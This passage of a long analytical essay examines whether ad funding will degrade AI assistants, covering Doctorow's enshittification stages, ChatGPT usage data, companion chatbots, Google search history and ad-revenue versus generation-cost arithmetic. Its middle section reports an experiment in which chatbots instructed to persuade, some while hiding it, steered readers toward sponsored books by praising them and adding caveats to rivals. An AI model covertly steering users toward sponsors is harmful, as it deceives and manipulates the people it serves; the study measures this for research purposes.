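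The models are still useful for identifying what to measure: how much users lose by switching, how closely rivals substitute for each other, and how much ads bother people. They are much less reliable for forecasting how many ads ChatGPT will carry in 2030.

### Doctorow's stages of decline

Doctorow's account of how platforms get worse is better known than either model. *Tiktok's enshittification*, a January 2023 essay on his blog Pluralistic, adds two stages to the pattern in which a platform treats its users well and later mistreats them. Once the platform has locked in its business customers too, it takes back the value for itself, and finally it dies.

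One of Doctorow's examples is Amazon, which used investors' money to sell goods below cost for years, drawing in shoppers and weakening the shops they might have gone back to. It then attracted independent sellers with low commissions. By the time of the essay, he says, those sellers were paying more than 45% of the sale price in fees and bidding against one another for places in the search results. He says Facebook treated publishers the same way, filling people's feeds with their articles and then cutting the traffic once the publishers depended on it.

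Unlike both economic models, the stages include business customers becoming trapped too. Advertisers and shops that come to depend on an assistant for sales might see their own terms worsen after the users' terms have. But the stages apply only where there are business customers. An assistant funded entirely by subscriptions can overcharge its users, but it has no advertisers to favour at their expense.

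In his 2023 essay, Doctorow calls the decline "seemingly inevitable". The following year he gave a more useful version, which explains why it happens when it does. Companies always wanted to take more from users, he argues, but four things held them back: competition, regulation, users' ability to help themselves (with ad blockers, for example), and employees who refused to make a product worse. Decline sets in as these constraints weaken. Companies carry it out through what he calls "twiddling", constantly adjusting prices and rankings for each user. Twiddling also frees a company from the compromise of a single price, because it can offer new users better terms than old ones.

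Doctorow's account doesn't say when a stage should begin or how much decline would count, so a service that is still good can always be described as being in the first stage. Its prediction that the platform eventually dies is also doubtful. Doctorow called Facebook "terminally enshittified" in January 2023, but its owner took in more than $200 billion in 2025. He concedes that even trapped users will leave if a company pushes them too far, but that gives the company a reason to stop well before it kills its product. The four constraints are worth keeping because one can check whether each is weakening.

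### A three-factor test from a forum post

In February 2026, the month OpenAI began testing ads, a forum post contrasted two businesses that had both started out with firm rules about advertising. In its writer's view, the New York Times has kept ethical limits on ads for 175 years, while Google gave way within 15. The post proposes three factors to explain this:

- whether the business has a strong incentive to blur the line between ads and content
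- whether it has a strong incentive to support its ads by unethical means, such as tracking people across the web
- whether lock-in makes it hard for customers to leave.

The writer argues that a newspaper earns little by disguising ads as journalism, and that an annoyed reader can buy another paper. Google could profit greatly from disguising ads, and its users had nowhere better to go. The writer thinks OpenAI's incentives are closer to Google's than to a newspaper's, and that chatbot lock-in is limited for now but growing as assistants remember more about their users. The writer has no complaint about OpenAI's present ad policy but would be surprised if it lasted.

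Unlike Doctorow's stages, this test can give a favourable result, and it includes a business that did not decline. It also distinguishes between disguising ads and showing many of them, which the nuisance model cannot do because it assumes viewers always recognise an ad.

Two cases are few for testing three factors, and the writer chose the factors already knowing how both cases had turned out. The New York Times differs from Google in other ways that could explain the result, most importantly in having paying readers. The claim that newspapers have little to gain from questionable conduct is also hard to reconcile with the fact that news sites were among the many businesses tracking people around the web by 2014. The post also uses the idea of lock-in loosely. It says people are stuck with Google because Google is by far the best way to find things, but that is a reason to stay rather than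 an obstacle to leaving. Those users could quickly move to a better search engine, whereas people with a true switching cost would hesitate even if a better one existed.

### Errors of comparison

Doctorow's examples, which include Amazon, Facebook, Twitter and Google, are all services he thinks got worse, so they cannot be used to estimate how often services get worse. Suppose 20 services began with few ads and 12 later filled up with them. Anyone who studied only those 12 would conclude that light advertising never lasts, even though it lasted in 8 of the 20 cases. A fair sample has to be chosen by how services started, regardless of how they turned out. It would include subscription services such as Netflix and messaging services such as WhatsApp.

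A difference can also last in part, though people argue as if it must either survive whole or vanish. Ad coverage, the share of answers that carry at least one ad, could double from New Street Research's estimate of 20% and still leave most of ChatGPT's answers without ads. Free users could see many ads while subscribers see none. A useful prediction therefore specifies a quantity, a group of users and a date. "Subscribers to the $20 plan will see ads by 2028" is much easier to test than "assistants will go the way of Facebook."

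Finally, a company with ads won't always tune its product for time spent, though many people assume it will. Google's search ads make money without long visits. The broadcasting model doesn't support the assumption either, because its channels compete for viewers, and the time each viewer spends watching doesn't vary. A company without ads could also tune its product for time spent. People tend to cancel subscriptions they seldom use, so a company that relies on monthly fees also has a reason to bring its users back often.

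## Testing task-driven use

Task-driven use sets assistants apart from feeds only while most people keep bringing tasks to them and those requests restrain what the company does. The second condition is less certain, because a company can answer a request in a way that suits its sponsors. Usage data can show whether people keep bringing tasks, and Google search is the best precedent for whether requests restrain a company.

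### What people asked ChatGPT for

The most detailed account of ChatGPT use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI and outside economists. The paper sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. It covered logged-in adults on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and excluded business accounts, deleted conversations and people who had opted out of having their messages used for training.

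A language model labelled each message, using up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context. The researchers did not read any of the messages, but they checked the model's labels against human judgements on a public set of chatbot conversations. One label recorded what the person wanted. "Asking" means seeking information or advice. "Doing" means requesting output, such as an email or a piece of code. "Expressing" covers messages that do neither.

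Asking made up 49% of messages over the whole period, doing 40% and expressing 11%. In July 2024, asking and doing had equal shares, and expressing was just under 8%. By late June 2025, asking had risen to 51.6% and expressing to 13.8%, while doing had fallen to 34.6%.

Another label recorded whether a message was probably part of someone's job. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Work messages to ChatGPT still more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, while other messages grew eightfold, to 1.9 billion. The paper attributes most of the shift to existing users changing their habits, not to new users with different ones.

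At least four-fifths of non-work messages in June 2025 still asked for information or for something to be made, so this was not a shift from tasks to idle chat. Even if every expressing message had come from outside work, such messages would have been only 19% of non-work messages (13.8 ÷ 73). The labelling instructions give a factual question, "does ice reduce pimples?", as an example of a non-work message. Messages counted as work only if they related to employment, so a student's homework would normally be non-work, and requests for tutoring or teaching alone made up about 10% of all messages.

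The labels are only a rough guide to purpose. "Thanks, that worked" is labeled "expressing", though it comes at the end of a task. If someone asks about shipwrecks until midnight, each question is labeled "asking", though they may only be passing the time.

Companionship looked rare, with 1.9% of messages concerning relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% involving games or role play. These shares probably understate the time involved if such conversations run long, because the researchers sampled one message per conversation regardless of its length. They also excluded anyone who gave an age under 18.

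The researchers also inferred satisfaction from the user's next message. Self-expression had more than seven good reactions for every bad one, compared with 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media. People have much more reason to complain about code that fails to run than about a pleasant chat. A company that judged its assistant by these reactions would have a reason to encourage conversation, even if it sold no ads.

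### How use had changed by September 2026

OpenAI now publishes similar figures under the name Signals, based on a million messages a month. Using the October 2026 release, Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, found that the work-related share of messages fell from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026, leaving about 68% unrelated to work.

The two sets of figures disagree even for the same months, so they don't show that non-work use has fallen back from 73%. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) points out that information-seeking made up 18.3% of messages in June 2025 in Signals, but 24% in the earlier study. Both used the same labelling instructions, and OpenAI has not explained the gap. Comparisons are safer within Signals, which the next table uses.

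| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Everything else, including self-expression | 7.6% | 16.9% |

Some of the fall in work and technical help may reflect people moving to other products. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only plans that individuals manage and leaves out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding tool.

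The last row is what remains after subtracting the other five. It combines self-expression (greetings, role play and personal reflection) with questions about the model and messages too unclear to label. It has more than doubled, and figures from individual countries suggest that expressing accounts for part of the increase. *How do Indians use ChatGPT?* (Khandelwal, 2026) found that the share of expressing had risen in India while the share of asking had fallen, both at work and outside it. In Spain, about half of non-work use is asking, followed by expressing and then doing, according to Xataka's *Creíamos que la IA iba a escribir por nosotros*. *Ako Slováci používajú umelú inteligencia?*, by the Slovak blogger Mikolaj, calculated from the same release that expressing made up 29.4% of Slovakia's messages in September 2026, slightly more than doing.

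Data from three countries can't establish a worldwide share, and the Slovak figure is one person's calculation. Still, the figures fit poorly with OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which presents AI as moving from something people ask to something they put to work. Its main evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. That comparison doesn't show a change over time, and work's share of messages has been shrinking.

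People also use the paid plans more for work. Mikolaj puts the worldwide work-related share at 24.7% on the Free plan, 42.4% on Go, 50.8% on Plus and 68.1% on Pro. OpenAI shows ads on Free and Go, so its advertisers mostly reach people who are not using it for work. Those people may use it for just as many tasks, but if conversation for its own sake keeps growing, it would matter most on the ad-funded plans.

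Having a task does not keep use low either. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The message count is the better evidence, because a running total of kinds of task tried can only go up. It suggests that a company can increase engagement by giving people more reasons to visit, without making each visit longer.

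### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots talk to people as a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. They use the same kind of language model as assistants, but people don't need a task to use them. Users of Chai, one such app, average more than an hour a day on it.

Many users of AI companions are young, though estimates depend on what counts as a companion. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. The Pew Research Center reported in December 2025 that 9% of American teenagers used Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps, while 59% used ChatGPT. Other companion apps are unlikely to account for the whole gap between the surveys, so some of the teenagers in the first one probably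 had a general assistant in mind.

If so, whether a chatbot is an assistant or a companion depends partly on the user. A teenager can ask ChatGPT for help with an essay and then stay to talk about a friend. The company can benefit from the longer conversation without building a new product.

Some companies have gone further, such as xAI, which added animated companions to its assistant, Grok, in July 2025. Character.AI, by contrast, barred under-18s from open-ended conversation in November 2025, after families had sued over harm to their children. That decision shows how much outside pressure it can take before a company limits a product that people use for its own sake.

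Task-driven use therefore only partly passes the test of imagining the same product after growth has stopped. A request for a tax calculation will still end when the user has the number. But people can also use a language model for companionship, so the balance between the two uses could change even if the technology stays the same.

### Feeds and unprompted updates

Assistant companies have also tried offering content that users didn't request. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Pulse, which does research overnight using a person's past chats and, if they allow it, their calendar and email. It presents the results as cards in the morning. At first it was available only on phones, to subscribers to the most expensive individual plan.

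Pulse shows users cards without waiting for a request, but each day's cards run out. OpenAI presented this limit as a deliberate contrast with products that keep people scrolling. It is weaker than the limit a task provides, because OpenAI decides how many cards make up a morning's update and could add more, whereas a user who has finished a cover letter has no use for another.

Two other products from the same week had no such limit. Meta put Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, into the app for its assistant. OpenAI released Sora, a separate app with a similar feed, but announced in March 2026 that it would close the app. Both products launched while ChatGPT was still growing fast, so companies did not wait for the market to mature before experimenting with feeds. Sora's closure shows that a company whose assistant has users won't necessarily attract an audience for a feed.

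### Google search as a precedent

Google search is the closest precedent because people come to it with a request and advertisers pay for the answers. Its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, were still graduate students when they predicted, in an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), that ad-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers."

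In their own prototype, the top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. They wrote that a search engine that took money for phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They worried most about bias too small to notice, such as a slight boost for friendly companies and a slight penalty for their competitors. They also observed that a better search engine would need fewer ads, because people would find what they wanted without ads.

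Google started selling text ads two years later and kept them separate from the ordinary results, but the separation became harder to see. Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* recalls that the ads once had a coloured background, which faded to white, and that the words "sponsored link" were replaced by a yellow badge and then by a small bold "Ad". The piece responds to OpenAI's promise that ChatGPT's ads would be "visually separated" from its answers. For now, OpenAI does this with a grey background and the word "Sponsored".

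Google has since brought back the word "Sponsored", and in October 2025 it grouped its text ads under a larger heading with a button to hide them. But the earlier fading happened in small steps over many years, and a promise to keep ads visually separate would have allowed nearly all of those steps.

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in the antitrust case *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that accompany it. He cited a 2020 Google study indicating that the company would not lose search revenue if it significantly reduced the quality of its results. He treated this freedom to make search worse as evidence of monopoly power, comparable to the freedom to raise prices.

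The judge found only that Google could lower quality without losing money, and he also called its search engine the best in the industry. Google handled about 90% of American searches, so its users had less choice than assistant users do today. Still, the decision is evidence against the idea that a task protects users by making failure obvious, because Google's users came with specific requests and the company could have served them worse without losing money.

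Google Search is a more reassuring precedent on time spent. Google has long said it wants people to leave its site as quickly as possible, and searches have stayed short despite the ads.

In internal emails from 2019 that became evidence in the case, Ben Gomes, then Google's head of search, resisted pressure to increase the number of searches. He pointed out that his team could easily do so in ways that hurt users, for example by turning off spelling correction so that people had to search again. Google denies that its ad business affects its ordinary results, and the emails show an argument but no decision to make search worse. A similar risk to watch for in an assistant is that a company could profit from answers that require a follow-up question, even if it doesn't try to lengthen visits.

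### An experiment in steering shoppers

An assistant both ranks and describes the options, so it can steer people in a way that a page of links cannot. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. The researchers recruited 2,012 American e-book readers and asked each to choose one book to receive from a catalogue of more than 5,000. They had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so readers who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

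One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For one of these groups, the chatbot put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. For the other three, it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The table shows how often people chose sponsored books and how accurately they could identify the promoted books afterwards. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero for accuracy.

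| Method of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

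Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points over neutral descriptions. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded.

The chatbots praised the sponsored books and presented the others less favorably, by adding caveats or describing them flatly. This resembles the penalty for competitors that Brin and Page had warned about. Of the techniques the chatbots used, these two were most strongly associated with the choice of a sponsored book. The evidence for these particular techniques is only correlational, since when to use each one was left to the models.

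Labels did not do much to protect people. More than half of those who had been told about the promotion still went along with it (55.5%, compared with 61.2% without labels). The difference was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show labels to be useless, because the margins of error allow for a reduction of roughly 12 points. The researchers also recruited the group with labels a few weeks after the group without them, which makes the comparison slightly less secure than one within a single study.

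It is harder to say whether the steering harmed anyone. The researchers offered everyone a $1 bonus in place of the book, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbot created real conviction. But most people in every group preferred the dollar, so the books can't have mattered much to them, and a reader steered from one well-reviewed novel to another has lost little. When people learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. People choosing a mortgage might resist steering more, or they might rely on the assistant more because they know less about mortgages.

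None of the five groups saw ads the way OpenAI says ChatGPT shows them today, in a separate box beside an impartial answer. But the experiment does measure the incentive to abandon that separation. An advertiser who pays per sale would get more than twice as many sales from a chatbot that argues for its product as from one that only lists it first.

### What a task protects against

Task-driven use partly protects users from assistants tuned to increase time spent. A person who wants a recipe will resent an assistant that drags out the answer, and ads did not turn Google search into something people scroll through. This part of the difference between assistants and feeds is structural, but it covers only requests. Task-driven use doesn't protect people who come to talk, whose share appears to be growing, and it doesn't stop a company from adding a feed next to the text box or seeking more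 visits.

Readers can check this with Signals. If expressing messages outnumber doing messages worldwide by the end of 2028, as they already seem to in Slovakia, the protection that task-driven use provides will cover a much smaller part of what people do with ChatGPT.

Having a task gives users almost no protection against being steered towards sponsors, and it can make matters worse. A company has to guess what someone scrolling through a feed wants, but someone who asks an assistant which dishwasher to buy has told the company what they want and that they are ready to pay. They also expect the answer to favour one product, so if a sponsor has influenced the choice, they may have no way to tell and therefore no reason to leave.

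Steering is limited mainly because most tasks give a company nothing to sell. Search Engine Journal's *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel* describes an analysis by the research firm SparkToro of 41,961 conversations from people who had agreed to share their ChatGPT history. Only 6.9% showed any intention to buy, and about 88% of ChatGPT's replies named no brand, product or business. The volunteers may not be typical, but even if the true share were several times higher, most conversations would have no obvious sponsor. However, because conversations with an intention to buy are scarce, each one is more valuable to a company that depends on ads. In those conversations, the company's decision to keep ads out of the answer protects the user, and nothing about the task holds the company to that decision.

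## Testing generation costs

People who come to an assistant to talk have no task whose completion would end the visit, but the company still pays for the computing behind each reply. As long as replies cost more than they earn, the company has a reason not to keep them talking. That reason may weaken as ads spread and computing gets cheaper.

### When an extra answer makes money

A company's monthly profit from one user is roughly

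f + m(kv/1000 − c)

where f is the monthly fee, m is the number of answers, k is ad coverage, v is the price per thousand ads and c is the generation cost of an answer. The formula leaves out staff, training and other costs that don't change when one person asks one more question. It also assumes that an answer with ads has only one.

The fee doesn't depend on how many questions the user asks, so one more answer changes profit by kv/1000 − c, where kv/1000 is the average ad revenue per answer and c is the cost of an answer. More use raises profit only when kv/1000 is greater than c.

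If 26% of answers carry an ad and advertisers pay $25 per thousand ads shown, each answer earns 0.26 × 25 / 1000 = $0.0065 on average. At $60 per thousand, it earns $0.0156. If an answer costs one cent to generate, the company loses about a third of a cent on each extra answer at the lower price and gains more than half a cent at the higher one.

People have reported all three of these advertising figures for ChatGPT, but together they make its ads look more lucrative than they are.

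### What advertisers pay

OpenAI charged about $60 per thousand ads when it launched ChatGPT ads in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly launches ChatGPT ads at premium TV prices*, which credits The Information. Nine weeks later, Digiday's *‘Everything is coming down’* reported that some advertisers were paying as little as $25. One agency's average was near $45, and Ad Age had reported prices as low as $15. OpenAI had also cut the minimum spend from $250,000 to $50,000.

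Prices normally fall for a new kind of ad. Netflix charged $55 to $65 per thousand impressions when it introduced ads in 2022, and $20 to $30 within a year. Established products charge even less. Digiday gives averages of $4.82 for Facebook, $7.63 for Instagram and $3.02 for TikTok. LinkedIn is an exception at $39.19, which shows that advertisers will keep paying a high price to reach the right people.

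Most ChatGPT advertisers no longer pay per thousand ads, so to get the price per thousand that the formula uses, we have to multiply the price per click by the number of clicks that a thousand ads receive.

The Czech trade report *Reklama v ChatGPT má první česká data. Nejlépe fungují produktové feedy* (MAM, 2026) says Americans click on about 0.73% of the ads in ChatGPT. The largest account whose prices are public paid $1.72 per click. At those rates, a thousand ads would bring in about $12.56 (7.3 × $1.72). The Czech figures are similar. Five advertisers there received 1,426 clicks from 180,000 ads and paid about 30 koruna per click, which is 238 koruna, or roughly €10, per thousand ads.

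Other advertisers pay much more. *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads, Advertisers Still Don't Know What 'Good' Looks Like* (Osmundson, 2026) gives a range of $3 to $22 a click. OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. OpenAI uses a second-price auction, in which the winner pays about what it takes to beat the next bidder, so the price can be well below the maximum bid. Digiday reports that New Street Research, whose model assumed about $5 a click, has since cautioned that this may be too high. The $12.56 estimate is based on one account's spending over 15 days, so it could easily be off by a factor of two.

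### Whether the prices can hold

Even $1.72 may be more than a click is worth. "Can Advertising Fund Free AI?", a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, compares visits from ChatGPT ads with visits from Google search ads. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S.* reports the results for 102 websites that fully track their sales. In American traffic, a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought the site $0.89 in revenue, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a search ad.

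The researchers then asked what a ChatGPT click would have to cost for advertisers to earn as much per dollar spent as they do on Google. The typical search click in their data cost $0.72. Multiplying that by the ratio of the two revenues gives $0.72 × 0.89 / 2.45, or about $0.26. At that price, a thousand ChatGPT ads would bring OpenAI only about $1.90.

The $0.26 estimate is uncertain because one advertiser made 66% of the sales. Of the 87 advertisers who bought both kinds of ad, 73 sold nothing through ChatGPT. When the researchers redrew their sample of advertisers at random, the estimate ranged from $0.05 to $0.57. They also counted only purchases made during the visit that followed a click, so they missed people who saw an ad and came back later to buy. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) cites an online shop that earned three times what it spent on the ads.

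Still, even the top of the range is a third of what the known account paid. Advertisers may be paying extra only until they learn how a new kind of ad works. OpenAI could keep prices up by matching ads to people better. Google has had trouble here too, despite long experience selling ads. One of its executives named "the lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode", its conversational search, as a reason for slower growth in search revenue, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Vs. Google Search Ads*.

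### How many answers carry an ad

The 26% comes from the research firm Similarweb, which observes the conversations of a panel of users. It found ads in 14% of ChatGPT's US desktop chats in May 2026 and in 26% in June, according to PPC Land's *Similarweb opens AI ad data* (2026). But the formula uses the share of answers with ads, and a chat can contain many answers. If chats averaged four answers and those with ads had one ad each, ads in 26% of chats would mean ads in 6.5% of answers. Similarweb later described the same 26% as a share of answers, and news outlets such as Asianet Newsable repeated that description.

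*ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Evertune, the marketing company where Robinson works, ran more than 401,000 prompts in May and June 2026 and found ads in about 13% of the responses. The share ranged from 6.7% for prompts about games to 17.8% for prompts about home and garden. Evertune tracks brands, so its prompts probably lean towards things people buy, which would make 13% too high for ordinary use. But the figure could be too low if Evertune sent its prompts one at a time, because Similarweb found that two-thirds of ads appear after the second prompt or later.

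Ads appear far more often in answers to commercial questions. MAM reports that the Czech firm Marketing Miner found ads in 74.7% of 10,800 answers to such questions in September 2026. In *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads*, the American agency Seer Interactive found them in 77% of the responses it tracks for its clients.

The table shows what a thousand answers would earn at each price if 13% or 26% of them carried ads. A company gains from more use if a thousand answers cost less to generate than they earn.

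| Price per thousand ads | Where the price comes from | Revenue per thousand answers, 13% coverage | Revenue per thousand answers, 26% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60.00 | Launch price | $7.80 | $15.60 |
| $25.00 | Low price nine weeks later | $3.25 | $6.50 |
| $12.56 | 0.73% of ads clicked, at $1.72 a click | $1.63 | $3.26 |
| $1.90 | 0.73% of ads clicked, at $0.26 a click | $0.25 | $0.49 |

A company can't raise k without limit, because ads may put people off and reduce m. Kaiser and Schulze looked for this effect by counting unpaid visits from ChatGPT to 1,898 websites. In the 13 weeks after ads arrived, those visits fell by an estimated 6% to 8% compared with the European Union, which had no ads yet. The evidence is weak because four of the five groups of countries compared with the EU were already following a different trend from it before they got ads, so something other than ads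 may explain the fall.

### A check from total revenue

OpenAI's total ad revenue provides a check on these estimates. On 31 August 2026 the company announced a run rate of $1 billion a year from ads. According to the usage study, ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, or about 950 billion a year. That works out to about $1.05 of ad revenue per thousand messages.

That is a sixth of the $6.50 that 26% coverage and a price of $25 would produce. Several things explain the gap:

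- ChatGPT had ads in just over 40 countries, and in many of them they had only just begun. Most of the world's messages could earn little or nothing.
- The message count includes paid plans. OpenAI shows no ads on Plus or Pro, to users it believes are under 18, or beside conversations about sensitive subjects such as health.
- The $6.50 itself is too high, because it treats a share of chats as a share of answers and uses a price that most advertisers no longer pay.

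The age of the message count has the opposite effect. The count dates from June 2025 and ChatGPT has grown since, so the true revenue per thousand messages was probably below $1.05, which would make the gap with the $6.50 even wider.

The better estimate in the table, $1.63, is based on 13% coverage at $12.56 per thousand and is much closer to $1.05. The remaining gap is about what you would expect if coverage was lower outside the first few countries. Average coverage of 8.4% across all messages would close it.

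Revenue has risen since. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports a run rate of $2 billion just before the holidays, which doubles the estimate to about $2.10 per thousand messages. The $3 billion in the headline is less useful here because OpenAI's finance chief calculated it by scaling up revenue from Cyber Monday alone, as the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 explains in *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？*.

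### What an answer costs

Assistant companies seldom reveal their generation costs, but the prices they charge developers are a rough guide. Developers pay by the token, which is a word or part of a word. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged $1.25 per million tokens the model read and $10 per million it wrote.

If a short question and a little earlier conversation total 1,000 tokens and the reply is 400 tokens, the input costs $0.00125 and the output $0.004 at those prices. That is about half a cent per answer, or $5.25 per thousand.

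If the model reads 100,000 tokens of web pages for a research task and writes 20,000, most of them reasoning that the user never sees, the task costs $0.125 plus $0.20, or about 33 cents. That is as much as about 60 short answers. The token counts are invented, but they give a fair idea of the difference in scale.

These are prices, so OpenAI's costs were presumably lower. OpenAI can also give free users a smaller, cheaper model than the one it sells to developers.

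A thousand short answers probably cost OpenAI less than the $5.25 it charged developers for them in 2025. By late 2026, ads brought in one or two dollars per thousand messages, or 20% to 40% of that price. Unless OpenAI can generate answers for well under half of that price, ads cover only part of the cost of an average answer.

OpenAI's treatment of free users is consistent with this. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) says that ads help pay for the infrastructure behind its free and low-cost plans. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. A user who sees no ads and pays no fee brings in no revenue, so the company loses money on every message and wants fewer of them. OpenAI also limits the messages of free users who do see ads. It would have less reason to do that if each message made money, although a limit also pushes people to subscribe.

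By contrast, assistants probably already make money on short commercial questions, such as which dishwasher to buy. With ads in 77% of answers and a price of $12.56 per thousand ads, a thousand answers earn about $9.67. The Czech figures, which come from a single market, give about €7.60. Both exceed the $5.25 that a thousand short answers would have cost at OpenAI's developer prices in 2025.

That result depends on ad prices. If advertisers paid only $0.26 a click, the same thousand commercial answers would earn about $1.46 and lose money unless generation costs had fallen a great deal.

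### Whether costs are falling

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of matching a fixed score on a test fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. "The Price of Progress" (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found a slower fall, by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, and attributed it to cheaper hardware, more efficient software and competition between sellers.

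If OpenAI had kept offering answers of the same quality as in August 2025, a fivefold fall would have cut the cost of a thousand short answers from $5.25 to $1.05 by August 2026. Ads were bringing in the same amount at the time, so the average answer would have roughly broken even.

But companies use much of the saving to give people better models rather than keeping quality constant. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on difficult tests has come from models that cost more to run. A model that reasons before it replies may write ten times as many tokens as one that replies at once, so the price of a token can fall by 90% while the cost of an answer stays the same. The formula depends on the cost of the answer that the company actually gives.

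For companies that sell tasks to businesses, the cost per finished task is the more useful measure, and it has reportedly fallen less. Anthropic claims in the filing for its share sale that Claude Opus 5.5 reduced customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). That figure describes what customers pay, and Anthropic's own costs may have fallen by more or less. A 40% cut is substantial for one new version, but a task that cost 33 cents would still cost about 20 cents.

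A company therefore has some choice over its generation cost. It can spend more on answers to win users from rivals, or it can let the cost fall and keep the savings. Companies have a strong reason to spend while several of them are competing to have the best model. If that competition slowed, they could run a good enough model very cheaply, and generation costs would do much less to discourage long conversations. The transitional argument is therefore right that today's answers are expensive partly because companies are competing in a young market.

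### Three ways of charging

Generation costs affect a company's behaviour differently depending on how it charges. In the table, p is the price a customer pays for one answer when the company bills by use.

| How the company charges | Change in profit from one more answer | What heavy use does |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee without ads | −c | Costs the company money |
| Free with ads | kv/1000 − c | Pays only if ad revenue exceeds the generation cost |
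| Billing by use | p − c | Pays whenever the price exceeds the generation cost |

Under a flat fee, every answer reduces the profit. At the developer prices above, a $20 subscription would cover about 3,800 short answers a month but only about 61 research tasks. Most people use far less than they pay for and subsidise the few who use more. In January 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month Pro plan because people used it more than the company expected.

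The company still wants subscribers to come back often, since people who rarely use a subscription tend to cancel it, but it wants them to ask for little. It also has a reason to save on each answer, perhaps by sending questions to a cheaper model or setting tighter limits. This makes the assistant less likely to keep users talking, but more likely to do less work than they paid for.

Billing by use reverses the incentive, because a company that charges by the token earns more when a model writes more, even if the extra text doesn't help. In that respect it resembles a feed company more than a flat-fee company does. But customers see their bills rise with use, and businesses in particular check their bills. That may be why Anthropic tells investors about a cut in the cost per task, which alone would reduce its revenue per task. A person who scrolls through a feed for an extra hour gets no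 bill, and so has less reason to notice.

With ads, the company's incentive to encourage one more question varies by conversation. The formula uses average ad coverage, but the incentive depends on the chance of an ad in that particular answer. An ad is very likely when someone is comparing hotels but not when they are talking about a lonely weekend, and OpenAI says it keeps ads away from conversations about mental health. So in ChatGPT, ads are least likely to pay for the conversations that have no natural end.

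The companion app Chai is a reason not to rely on this, because its pop-up ads don't have to match the subject of a conversation. A company that pairs a cheap model with such ads can profit from companionship. OpenAI could do the same if it stopped tying ads to what people are discussing.

### Whether longer conversations pay

Ads have been appearing later in ChatGPT conversations. PYMNTS's *83% of ChatGPT Ad Triggers Don’t Exist in Traditional Search* (2026), which uses Similarweb's data, reports that the leading advertisers' ads moved from the seventh or eighth exchange to between the fourteenth and the twenty-second in the three weeks to 8 June 2026. Similarweb also found that 46% of users who began a conversation with no interest in buying anything showed some by the end. Both findings suggest that a longer conversation gives OpenAI more to sell.

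The company wouldn't necessarily benefit from stretching every conversation. At $12.56 per thousand, one ad earns about 1.3 cents. If it appears only at the fifteenth exchange, that revenue has to cover 15 answers, at less than a tenth of a cent each. The estimate from developer prices is several times higher, at half a cent an answer. Later answers can also cost more than earlier ones because the model has to process everything said so far.

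After the fourteenth exchange, however, the company has already paid for 14 answers, so only the cost and revenue of the next one bear on whether to prolong the conversation. If the user has started comparing products, that answer will probably earn more than it costs. The company therefore has a reason to prolong conversations that have turned to shopping, perhaps by suggesting another product to compare, and little reason to prolong the rest.

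### How much of the difference is structural

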